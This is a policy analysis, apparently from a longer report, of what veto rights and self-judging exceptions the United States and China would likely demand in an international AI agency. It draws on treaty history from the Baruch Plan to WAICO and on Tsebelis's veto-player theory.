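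Most of the design came from a report produced that spring by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Baruch added automatic punishment and a change to the veto, neither of which their report had proposed. Acheson thought these additions would almost certainly put off the Soviet Union and were worthless, because the only serious punishment for a great power was war. He preferred an authority whose controls would give other countries enough warning of a breach to protect themselves.

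Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Governments would have to destroy their existing bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Gromyko also rejected any weakening of the veto. The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported home that he opposed every proposal to amend the Charter in a General Assembly debate on the veto later that year.

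A year after tearing up the Charter in defence of the veto, Connally argued against a veto over disarmament. The United Nations' *Sixty-first Plenary Meeting* records a speaker quoting his argument that the jails would be nearly empty if suspects could veto the decisions of sheriffs and judges. The comparison is good, but it works just as well against the veto he had defended in San Francisco, which protects a great power that starts a war.

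On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved very little, because the Commission could only make recommendations and no system of control could work without the Soviet Union. The plan went to the Security Council, where in 1948 a Soviet veto blocked a resolution approving the Commission's work.

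### The veto or the order of disarmament

The Soviet Union may have refused the plan because it would have lost its veto. Gromyko objected to that part from the beginning, as Acheson had expected. The Soviet Union also had good reason to fear majority decisions, since it could count on very few votes in the UN of 1946.

But the United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed over who would disarm first. Under Baruch's plan, the international authority would take control in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while its rival was still armed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

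In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work, although the Security Council would keep control of what followed. This narrowed the disagreement about the veto but brought the two governments no closer to a treaty. That suggests the order of disarmament mattered at least as much as the veto.

The two disputes are hard to separate. During the early stages, the United States would have had both the only atomic bombs and a friendly majority. If that majority could have ordered punishment without a Soviet veto, the Soviet Union might have faced an atomic attack with the UN's approval. The same voting rule would have been much less frightening once the United States had disarmed.

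It is also possible that no rule would have won Soviet agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. A government that had already decided to get the weapon could have found a reason to reject almost any effective system of control. If so, the veto clause gave the Soviet Union a convenient argument against a plan it would have refused anyway.

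### What the cases prove about cause

The League shows that a veto is not enough to bring in a great power, because the United States would have had one and still stayed out. It can't show that a veto is unnecessary, because every great power that joined had one. The same is true of 1945, when all five permanent members received a veto and joined. The Baruch Plan would have denied the Soviet Union a veto, but it would also have required the country to accept foreign control of its nuclear industry before the United States disarmed. Any one of these terms could explain the Soviet refusal.

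The negotiations are better evidence than the results for the narrower claim that great powers want a veto over the use of force. In 1944 the United States asked for one in private, before it was negotiating with smaller states that it might have wanted to frighten. The Soviet Union first asked for a veto over everything and gave up parts of it under pressure, but it never gave up the power to block enforcement.

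The American offer in 1946 complicates even this. Baruch was willing to give up his own country's veto over punishment for atomic violations, but this risked little because the United States could expect to win the votes and no other country had a bomb. A government leading in AI might make a similar concession if it trusted the majority, and its rival would have the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union did.

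## What the United States demands of international bodies

An American president could negotiate the voting rule he wanted for an AI agency and still fail to bring the country in. The Constitution allows a president to make a treaty only if "two thirds of the Senators present concur". When all 100 senators vote, 67 must agree, so 34 can block a treaty. Every state has two senators, so the 17 smallest states, with less than a tenth of the country's people, could in theory supply all 34.

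The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, as Lodge tried to do with the League. The president must then accept them or abandon the treaty. Designers of an agency meant to include the United States therefore need to know what would win the sixty-seventh Senate vote, because the senator who casts it may care about different things from the diplomats who wrote the text.

### Ways round the two-thirds rule

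Presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They can ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary majority, as Bill Clinton did in 1994 for membership in the World Trade Organization. Congress used the same procedure in 1972 to approve a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers, so even arms control doesn't require a treaty. This route is easier than winning two-thirds of the Senate, but senators who oppose an ordinary bill can usually force its supporters to find 60 votes, and the House of Representatives has to agree as well.

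A president can also make an executive agreement on his own authority, but the next president can cancel it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, and the United States has since left, rejoined and left again as the presidency changed hands. Arms control also poses a legal obstacle, because a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has settled whether the law covers a limit on AI training, though opponents of such a limit would certainly argue that it does.

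A president cannot always give an international body's orders legal force inside the United States. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that George W. Bush could not make Texas obey a World Court judgment without a law from Congress to implement it. An agency that ordered a California company to stop a training run might face the same problem.

### The Connally reservation

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In August 1946 the Senate considered a declaration accepting that jurisdiction in advance for most legal disputes, except those over domestic matters. Normally the Court would decide whether a dispute fell within that exception. Senator Tom Connally, who had defended the veto at San Francisco the year before, proposed adding "as determined by the United States of America" to the exception. The Senate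 adopted his amendment by 51 votes to 12 and then approved the declaration by 60 to 2.

This was a self-judging exception, which lets a state refuse an obligation and decide for itself whether the conditions for refusing are met. The United States could not veto the Court's judgments, but it could keep a case from the Court by declaring it domestic.

The exception also protected America's opponents, because a state sued in the Court can rely on the limits that the suing state has placed on the Court's jurisdiction. When the United States sued Bulgaria for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board, Bulgaria invoked the Connally reservation, and the United States dropped the case in 1960.

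The Connally reservation had helped persuade the United States to accept the Court's jurisdiction, but it gave no protection in the case that mattered most. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and arming rebels against its government. The United States did not invoke the reservation, since it could hardly call an attack on another country a domestic matter. After losing the argument over jurisdiction, it walked out of the proceedings, and in 1985 it announced that it would no longer accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and the United States escaped the consequences only by vetoing a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

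### Joining an inspection system without a veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that the Senate will accept intrusive inspections without a US veto. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 in April 1997. The Convention's 41-member executive council makes substantive decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no member has a veto.

The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One required officials to obtain a search warrant before a challenge inspection if the site's owner refused entry, and another forbade inspectors to send chemical samples to laboratories abroad. The 1998 law that implements the Convention goes further and lets the president deny any request to inspect an American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention gives no such right, so a refusal could put the United States in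 breach of it, but no foreign government could force the United States to admit the inspectors.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how the other members would have reacted to a presidential refusal. Senators also had reasons to vote yes that had little to do with inspections. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under a 1985 law, and the main American chemical manufacturers' association supported the Convention, which would restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

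The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly making nuclear weapons. The United States, which is allowed to have them, volunteered to admit its inspectors to some sites. In 2004 the Senate consented to a broader inspection agreement that excludes activities with "direct national security significance", and the American government decides which activities those are. Although the IAEA's governing board can outvote the United States, it can't send inspectors into an American weapons laboratory.

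### The test ban

In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Opponents mainly doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them, or detect small tests by other countries. Some also objected that an inspection would need 30 votes on a council of 51, because they feared that other states would block inspections. The United States would have had no veto in the treaty's organisation, but this was not the main complaint, and a veto would not have prevented other states from blocking inspections.

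The test ban treaty, like many arms-control agreements, already let a member withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. George W. Bush later used a similar clause to leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Clinton had also promised to consider withdrawing if his advisers could no longer certify an essential type of warhead. Neither the test ban's withdrawal clause nor Clinton's promise satisfied senators who thought the basic obligation unwise, much as a veto in the League's Council had not satisfied opponents of Article 10.

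Party politics also played a part. Of the 55 Republican senators, four voted for the treaty. Republicans brought it to a vote after a few days of debate, although many senators in both parties wanted to postpone it. A slower process might have produced conditions like those of 1997, though it's hard to see which condition would have won over another 19 senators.

### A guaranteed seat on the seabed

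The 1994 agreement on seabed mining offered the United States more control than any of these. Ronald Reagan had refused to sign the UN's Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, largely because of the powers it gave an international authority over minerals on the deep ocean floor. Governments used the 1994 agreement to rewrite the mining rules to meet American objections.

The new rules reserve one of the 36 seats on the Seabed Authority's council for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in 1994. Only the United States fits that description, though the rules do not name it, and the seat would remain reserved for it even if China's economy became larger.

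The council needs consensus to adopt mining rules or decide how to share the revenue, so the United States could have blocked either. It could also have blocked budget proposals in the finance committee, which decides by consensus and includes the largest contributors. It would not have had a veto over individual mining projects, but the approval rule suits a country whose companies want to mine. If the Authority's experts recommend a project, it goes ahead unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in each of its groups of states, vote to reject it.

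Clinton sent the package to the Senate in 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it unanimously in 2004 and by 17 votes to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In July 2012 the number of senators publicly opposed to it reached 34, and its supporters gave up. Opponents disliked paying an international body a share of revenue from offshore oil and thought the Authority would infringe American sovereignty, regardless of any seat the United States had on its council.

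The resolution the committee approved also contained a self-judging exception. It declared that each country had the exclusive right to decide which of its activities were military and therefore exempt from the Convention's courts. The Law of the Sea Convention offered the Senate both kinds of protection, but it still failed. The United States has kept the option of acting alone. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for deep-sea mining under an American law, without the Authority's permission.

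### The court that reversed the veto

At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, the United States wanted the Security Council to control which cases went ahead. The United States could then have stopped a prosecution with its veto. The delegates instead agreed that the Council could suspend a case for twelve months at a time by passing a resolution. Any permanent member can veto that resolution and so keep the case going.

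The court must also leave a case to the accused person's own country if that country is genuinely dealing with it, but the court's judges decide what counts as genuine. The United States had therefore obtained neither a veto nor a self-judging exception, and it voted against the court's founding treaty. Clinton signed the treaty in his last weeks in office but advised against sending it to the Senate, and Bush announced in 2002 that the United States would not join. Congress then authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans whom the court detained. The dispute has lasted, and the Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists the court, along with AI, among the subjects of the president's September 2026 speech to the General Assembly.

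Britain and France joined the International Criminal Court on the terms the United States rejected, although France initially used a clause that exempted it from war crimes cases for up to seven years. Like the United States, both have a Security Council veto and send troops abroad. A permanent member can evidently accept a court it does not control, so American practice is a poor guide to what every great power requires.

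### Whether an exception can replace a veto

These cases support the claim that a veto does not guarantee ratification. They only partly support the claim that a self-judging exception can replace a veto. The United States accepted the World Court's jurisdiction, chemical inspections and nuclear inspections with such exceptions, but it did not ratify the test ban despite its exit clause, or the law of the sea treaty despite its exemption for military activities. The outcome probably depended on whether senators could accept the main obligation. When they can, an exception can remove a remaining fear, usually about inspectors or judges.

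At the inspection stage, a self-judging exception would do less damage to an AI agency than a veto. A veto would let a state block inspections anywhere, including in an ally's territory, while an exception would let it close only its own sites. The state would also have to refuse in public, after the agency had decided to inspect. The treaty could even allow the agency to treat repeated refusals as evidence of a breach, though the Senate might object.

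The exception would be much more dangerous if it applied to limits on training, because a government could then exceed them whenever it thought national security required it. Inspections raise the same difficulty, since a frontier laboratory may do military and commercial work in the same data centre. The president could honestly conclude that almost every important site was sensitive, and the Chinese government would claim the same exception.

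### What Washington says about AI

The Trump administration rejects international control of AI in terms that leave little room to discuss voting rules. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. According to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he instead offered exports of American technology and deals between sovereign governments. He also called fears of existential risk an ideological fixation, so he disputed the main reason for an agency as well as its powers.

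Five months later in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) gave a fuller explanation in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, arguing that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He told other governments not to join international efforts that were symbolic or sacrificed national self-determination. He also announced an industry-led American initiative to develop standards for AI agents, so he did not oppose all common standards.

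Trump repeated the rejection before the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, calling international supervision of AI a "globalist scheme" (RTL Today, *'Globalist scheme'*, 2026). Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just asked for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China endorsed. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would never put international order above its own interests (Watkins, *International system 'broken' and US will continue to act alone, Rubio says*, 2026).

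A veto might answer the complaint about sovereignty, since a body cannot easily control the United States if the United States can block its decisions. But none of these speeches includes a request for one, and the administration's other decisions suggest that a veto would have limited appeal. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. They included the UN's climate treaty and its scientific panel on climate change, which both work by consensus. The United States could have blocked their decisions as a member, but chose to leave anyway. The order did not cover the IAEA or the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has no veto in either, but both inspect countries that it distrusts, and it can keep them out of its own most sensitive sites.

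Washington supports some UN functions and lets others wither, according to Patrick and Zaritsky's *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) concludes that it does not seem ready to leave altogether. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan includes countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That is hard to do from outside, so Washington also has a reason to keep its place in bodies that discuss AI.

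The administration is more open to narrow cooperation. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said it was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw value in coordinating with other countries on some security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Later that month he proposed partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to a global framework (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). These would presumably exclude China, although the two governments have been willing to discuss AI incidents directly.

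### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Trump is a larger obstacle to joining an international agency, because Congress cannot negotiate a treaty or make a president submit one, and his term runs until January 2029. If he vetoed a bill authorising American membership, both houses would need two-thirds majorities to override him, so 34 senators could again be enough to block it.

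The new majority could still hold hearings on what an agency should do and add funding or instructions for talks to spending bills the president needs. It could also try to make it harder for a president to withdraw from the agency. The Constitution does not specify who may withdraw the United States from a treaty, and presidents have generally done it alone. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law could reassure China that an American commitment on AI would outlast one presidency, though no court has decided whether such a law binds the president.

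## What China's record suggests it would demand

The standing committee of China's legislature ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders control the outcome, so no legislator has a deciding vote like that of the sixty-seventh US senator. The leaders seldom explain their reasoning in public. The best guide to what they would demand of an AI agency is therefore how China has behaved in other organisations, with and without a veto.

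### How China has used its veto

The People's Republic took over China's seat on the Security Council from the government in Taiwan in 1971. Since then it has vetoed 21 draft resolutions, three alone and 18 with Russia. Some counts add an amendment on the Middle East that China and the Soviet Union blocked in 1972. None of these figures includes secret ballots on candidates for Secretary-General.

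China's first solitary veto, in August 1972, kept Bangladesh out of the United Nations. Bangladesh had broken away from Pakistan, China's ally, the year before. China let it in after Pakistan recognised it in 1974.

China used the other two vetoes to punish governments for their dealings with Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. In January 1997 it vetoed a plan to send 155 military observers to monitor the ceasefire in Guatemala's civil war. Guatemala recognised Taiwan and had invited its representatives to the signing of the peace accords. All 14 other Security Council members voted for the mission, and China allowed it ten days later, after talks with the Guatemalan government. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension of the UN force in Macedonia a few weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan, though it said the force had finished its work.

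Taiwan would matter even more to an AI agency, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. An agency that tracked chips would need Taiwan's cooperation, but China would not accept Taiwan as a member state. The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

All 18 joint vetoes date from 2007 or later. Ten concerned the civil war in Syria. The others covered Myanmar, Zimbabwe, Venezuela, North Korea, Gaza (twice), the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz (April 2026) and nuclear non-proliferation in Iran (September 2026). Russia's vote alone would have defeated each draft, so the vetoes show what China was willing to oppose in public but not what it would have blocked by itself.

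China has also let Russia veto alone more than 20 times since 2007. It abstained when Russia vetoed draft resolutions on the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and several on chemical weapons in Syria. China has not cast a veto without Russia since 1999, which suggests that it dislikes being the only country to vote no.

### Sovereignty and consent

Chinese diplomats usually justify their vetoes by arguing that states should not interfere in one another's internal affairs. When China vetoed a resolution on Myanmar's military government in 2007, its ambassador said the country's troubles were mainly an internal matter and did not threaten international peace. China argued similarly over Zimbabwe in 2008 and Venezuela in 2019.

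A related principle is that the UN should act inside a country only with its government's consent. China abstained in 2006 on sending UN peacekeepers to Darfur because Sudan's government had not agreed to them. In 2020 it twice joined Russia in vetoing resolutions to keep aid flowing into Syria through border crossings that the Syrian government did not control, and called for more respect for Syrian sovereignty.

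China applies these principles unevenly. It vetoed UN forces that Guatemala and Macedonia wanted. It also voted for the 2014 resolution that first sent aid across Syria's borders without the government's consent, and voted repeatedly for sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. Its two vetoes on Gaza blocked American drafts, which it criticised for not clearly demanding a ceasefire.

The war in Libya seems to have made China more cautious. In March 2011 it abstained on a resolution that authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, partly because the Arab League had asked for one. NATO's air campaign then helped rebels overthrow the government, and Chinese diplomats complained that NATO had stretched the resolution's terms. China cast its first veto on Syria that October. An AI agency could raise the same worry if its founders authorised inspections for one purpose and a later majority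 wanted to use them for another.

These disputes all concerned other countries. An agency that sent inspectors into a Chinese data centre without China's agreement would challenge the principle of consent much more directly.

### What China has joined without a veto

China has nevertheless joined several bodies that can outvote it. It joined the IAEA in 1984. In June 2025 the agency's board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. China voted against the finding but remained a member. The agency has little power over China itself, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which of its civilian plants the inspectors may visit.

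The Chemical Weapons Convention requires more of its members. China has been a member since the Convention took effect in 1997, and it cannot block a challenge inspection of its territory alone. It warned other members not to use such inspections to pry into security matters unrelated to chemical weapons. China had a particular reason to join, because the Convention made Japan responsible for destroying the chemical weapons that its army had left in China during the Second World War. In 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the Convention's inspectors name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. China voted against this too, and again remained a member.

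China accepted its harshest terms when it joined the WTO in 2001, after 15 years of negotiation. It can block new trade rules, since members adopt those by consensus, but rulings in disputes take effect unless all members agree to reject them, so China cannot veto a ruling against itself. For 12 years, other members could also restrict sudden surges of Chinese imports. In 2014 China lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, and it lifted them the following year.

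China agreed to all this because it wanted secure access to foreign markets. The closest equivalent an AI agency could offer is access to advanced American chips, since the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. MacAskill and Altman both propose rewarding countries that follow common rules, though neither designed the reward mainly with China in mind.

The 1996 negotiations on the nuclear test ban give the most direct evidence of the voting rule China would want for inspections. A draft of the treaty let a simple majority of its 51-member council, or 26 votes, approve an inspection. China wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. It settled with the United States on 30, which some American senators later complained was too high. China bargained hard to make inspections more difficult, but it did not insist on a veto. To stop an inspection under the final rule, China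 would need 21 other members to join it in withholding their votes. China has signed the treaty but, like the United States, has never ratified it.

### The South China Sea award

China has been much less willing to accept judgments that affect its territorial claims. It joined the Law of the Sea Convention in 1996, and in 2006 it used a clause in the Convention to exempt itself from compulsory arbitration over sea boundaries, historic titles and military activities. The Philippines brought a case anyway in 2013. The arbitrators decided that most of the case fell outside China's exemptions, and in July 2016 they ruled that China had no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over resources across most of the South China Sea.

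China had refused to take part in the proceedings, and it declared the award "null and void". It stayed in the Convention and kept its bases in the disputed waters. The United States had acted similarly in the Nicaragua case thirty years earlier.

The Connally reservation let the United States decide how far its own exception reached. China also had an exception in the South China Sea case, but the tribunal decided its scope in the 2016 award. After that, Beijing would have good reason to insist that any national security exception in an AI treaty be self-judging, especially if foreign judges or a majority of the members would otherwise interpret it.

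### What China proposes for AI

Xi Jinping set out China's position in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also supported talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI, so China has favoured an agency of some kind for at least three years.

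Premier Li Qiang followed this in July 2025 with a 13-point action plan and the proposal for WAICO, the organisation in Shanghai. According to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the plan's principles include safety, controllability, respect for sovereignty and an emphasis on development. Neither the initiative nor the plan contains a voting rule.

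Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They found it unusual in combining development as its main purpose with membership open to any state, regardless of its values. They also scored all 15 on whether they had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June 2026 WAICO scored one out of five, and nobody had specified who would make its decisions.

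The founding agreement followed a month later. It commits members to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which describes the organisation's aims and headquarters but not its voting rule. The phrase, which is standard in Chinese diplomacy, sounds more like consensus than majority voting, but it is not enough to infer a procedure from.

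China has helped found two development banks with very different voting rules. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016, votes depend largely on capital, and China holds about 26% of them. Choosing the bank's president or increasing its capital takes three-quarters of the votes, so China alone can block either. Chinese officials said that they had not sought a veto and that new members would dilute China's share, but a decade later the share is still large enough to block these decisions. In the New Development Bank, also founded in the 2010s, China accepted the same number of votes as Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, and none of the five has a veto.

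China may not need a formal veto in WAICO. The organisation is based in China, and its original 29 members included ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Xinhua reported that Xi presented its creation as an answer to the call of the Global South. China is unlikely to lose many votes among these members, and nothing in WAICO's stated aims suggests that it will inspect data centres.

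China did not sign the most prominent recent call for a stronger body, a September 2026 declaration by more than 20 mostly European countries. The declaration raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the IAEA, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). China made its own case for a UN framework to the Security Council that month, and in October it published the Xiong'an Vision, which Mills describes as a call for UN-centred rules and a larger say for developing countries.

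### The vote of November 2026

A vote in a General Assembly committee in late November tested support for a central UN role. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), based on a UN press release, reports that the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. The resolution would not be binding, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

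Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), which puts the abstentions at 42. China was not a sponsor, and neither report records how it voted. Mills considers the vote the UN's deepest institutional split over AI so far and links it to China's push for a UN-centred system.

Not all of the 57 states that voted against opposed UN involvement in AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft prejudged a separate UN process on digital policy. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no, according to the United Nations.

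China and Russia also do not always vote together on AI. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi cast the only five votes against a resolution on military uses of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### Whether China would accept being outvoted

China has some reason to think it would do well in a UN body with one vote per state. Developing countries make up about two-thirds of the UN's members, and China often votes with them. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states co-sponsored.

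Majorities have even protected China on a matter it considers wholly internal. In October 2022, Western governments asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate a report on abuses in China's Xinjiang region. No state has a veto there, but the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. If two of the 19 had changed sides, the debate would have gone ahead.

That margin is too thin to rely on for anything as important as a country's AI industry. Only 58% of the states that voted for or against the November draft supported it, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule. Smaller councils are even riskier. The Security Council split 13 to 2 on Syria in February 2012 and on North Korea in May 2022, with all ten elected members voting against China and Russia both times. A similar split in the council in Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would allow inspectors into a Chinese data centre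 despite China's opposition.

China has also never let a majority decide anything as important to it as a limit on AI training would be. The votes it lost at the IAEA and under the Chemical Weapons Convention were about Iran and Syria, not China itself. The WTO did rule against China's own export limits on rare earths, but those matter much less than a technology that its armed forces and much of its industry expect to use. China ignored the ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, which its leaders considered vital.

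China would therefore probably demand different protections for different decisions. It could leave technical standards or the choice of the agency's head to a majority vote if developing countries had enough seats. For inspections of its own sites, the test ban suggests that it might accept a high voting threshold, perhaps with the right to close the most sensitive buildings to inspectors. It would probably want a veto over binding limits on its training runs, because a friendly majority could change and a promise of fair procedure would not then be enough.

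The United States may push China towards a veto even if China could have accepted majority rule on its own terms. China is most comfortable with a UN body that gives each state one vote, which is the arrangement Washington has most reason to fear. China, in turn, would have reason to fear a council dominated by American allies. If the two governments cannot agree on whose friends should hold the majority, they may find it easier to give each other a veto.

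## What a veto is worth to its holder and what it costs the others

A veto's value depends on what each side would have had without it. Economists start from the participation condition, under which a state joins an organisation if it expects membership to be worth at least as much as staying out. The state can dislike some decisions as long as others make up for them.

### When membership is worth having

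Suppose a great power expects 70% of an AI agency's decisions to help it by 5 units each on some scale of national interest. It expects another 20% to harm it by 2 units each, and the last 10% to harm it by 50 units each, perhaps by halting training at its leading laboratory. Staying out of the agency is worth zero on the same scale.

The decisions the great power likes add 3.5 units to the value of the average decision, while minor nuisances subtract 0.4 and rare disasters subtract 5. The total is −1.9, so the great power refuses to join even though it expects to like seven decisions out of ten. With a veto over everything harmful, the average would rise to 3.5. A veto over only the worst decisions would raise it to 3.1, so almost all of the veto's value comes from blocking the rare disasters.

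The answer depends heavily on how common those disasters are assumed to be. If they made up 5% of decisions instead of 10%, and the other 5% made no difference to the great power, membership without a veto would be worth 0.6 units and it would join. No government can estimate such a risk to within five percentage points, and a government that has to defend the treaty to a suspicious legislature will probably assume the higher figure.

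Other members can also satisfy the participation condition by making it worse to stay out. If they denied advanced chips to non-members, and this set the great power back 3 units per decision, it would prefer membership at −1.9. China accepted WTO rulings it could not veto largely for this reason. But a veto does not remove burdens that the treaty itself imposes. If those burdens came to 4 units per decision, membership would be worth −0.5 even with a full veto. American senators saw Article 10 of the League Covenant in roughly this way.

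A rival's veto also lowers the value of membership. If China blocked half the decisions that helped the United States, the average US gain from the agency would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, but the United States would still join.

How much a veto harms the other members depends on what the great power would have done without one. Suppose the great power would lose 50 units from the order to halt training, and ten other members would gain 10 units each. If the great power would have joined anyway, its veto deprives the others of 100 units to save it 50. If it would have stayed out, the order would never have bound it, so the others lose nothing on that decision by granting the veto.

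### Why more veto holders mean less change

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of how vetoes affect a body's ability to act. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change policy. He wanted to compare national governments, where the veto players may be a president, a second chamber or the parties in a coalition, but the logic also applies to states on a council.

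The theory's main concept is the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the existing one. If the winset is empty, policy can't change, and if it is small, only small changes are possible. Adding a veto player can't enlarge the winset, because any change that satisfies three governments also satisfies any two of them. Moving two veto players further apart along the same line can't enlarge it either.

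Suppose China wants a limit on AI training of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the United States wants 10²⁷, and both hold vetoes. Suppose also that each judges any other limit by how many factors of ten separate it from the one it wants. If the existing limit is 10²⁶, it can't change, because China vetoes any increase and the United States vetoes any reduction. The same is true of every limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷.

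If the existing limit is 10²⁸, both governments want a lower one. The United States prefers 10²⁷, so it will accept anything between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. China will also accept anything in that range, so the whole range is the winset. If the United States came to prefer 10²⁷·⁵, it would no longer accept anything below 10²⁷, and the winset would shrink by half on a logarithmic scale.

If a third government that wants a limit of 10²⁸ gets a veto, the locked interval grows to span 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. The existing limit of 10²⁸, which two governments could have lowered, can then no longer move.

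A third veto does not always have this effect. If the newcomer wanted 10²⁶, between the other two positions, it would never object to a change that both of the others supported. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", according to Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003). Vetoes for Britain and France would therefore add little obstruction to an AI agency if their views always fell between those of Washington and Beijing. But a treaty grants vetoes for decades, over questions nobody has thought of yet.

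Who writes the proposals also matters. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls a veto player that can make take-it-or-leave-it offers an agenda setter. With an existing limit of 10²⁸ and only two vetoes, China would propose something just above 10²⁶, the lowest limit the United States would accept. The United States would propose 10²⁷, which China would also accept. The right to draft therefore changes the limit by almost a factor of ten in this case, but it has no effect when the limit is locked.

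Tsebelis also expects officials and judges to gain independence when veto players are far apart. If the head of an AI agency interpreted an ambiguous rule as setting a limit of 10²⁶, the United States and China could not agree on a correction, because one would want to loosen the limit and the other to tighten it. This would give the head considerable power unless each government could also veto the interpretation, as the MIRI draft allows.

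Tsebelis doesn't regard stable policy as good or bad in itself. People will want many veto players if they like the existing policy and few if they don't. A government that distrusts AI companies might welcome a limit that vetoes made hard to change, provided it was low enough to begin with.

### Whom deadlock favours

Political scientists usually assume that the existing policy, or status quo, continues if nobody agrees on a change. Tsebelis does too, but says "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because the rules sometimes produce a different result when there is no agreement. For an AI agency, the choice of default may matter as much as the choice of who gets a veto.

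Suppose American companies plan ten large training runs. The United States wants all ten to go ahead, while China would accept only three. If a run can proceed unless the agency votes to stop it, the United States can veto every prohibition and all ten proceed. If a run can proceed only after the agency votes to approve it, China can veto seven approvals and only three proceed. The outcomes differ because the default rule changes, while both governments' vetoes and preferences stay the same.

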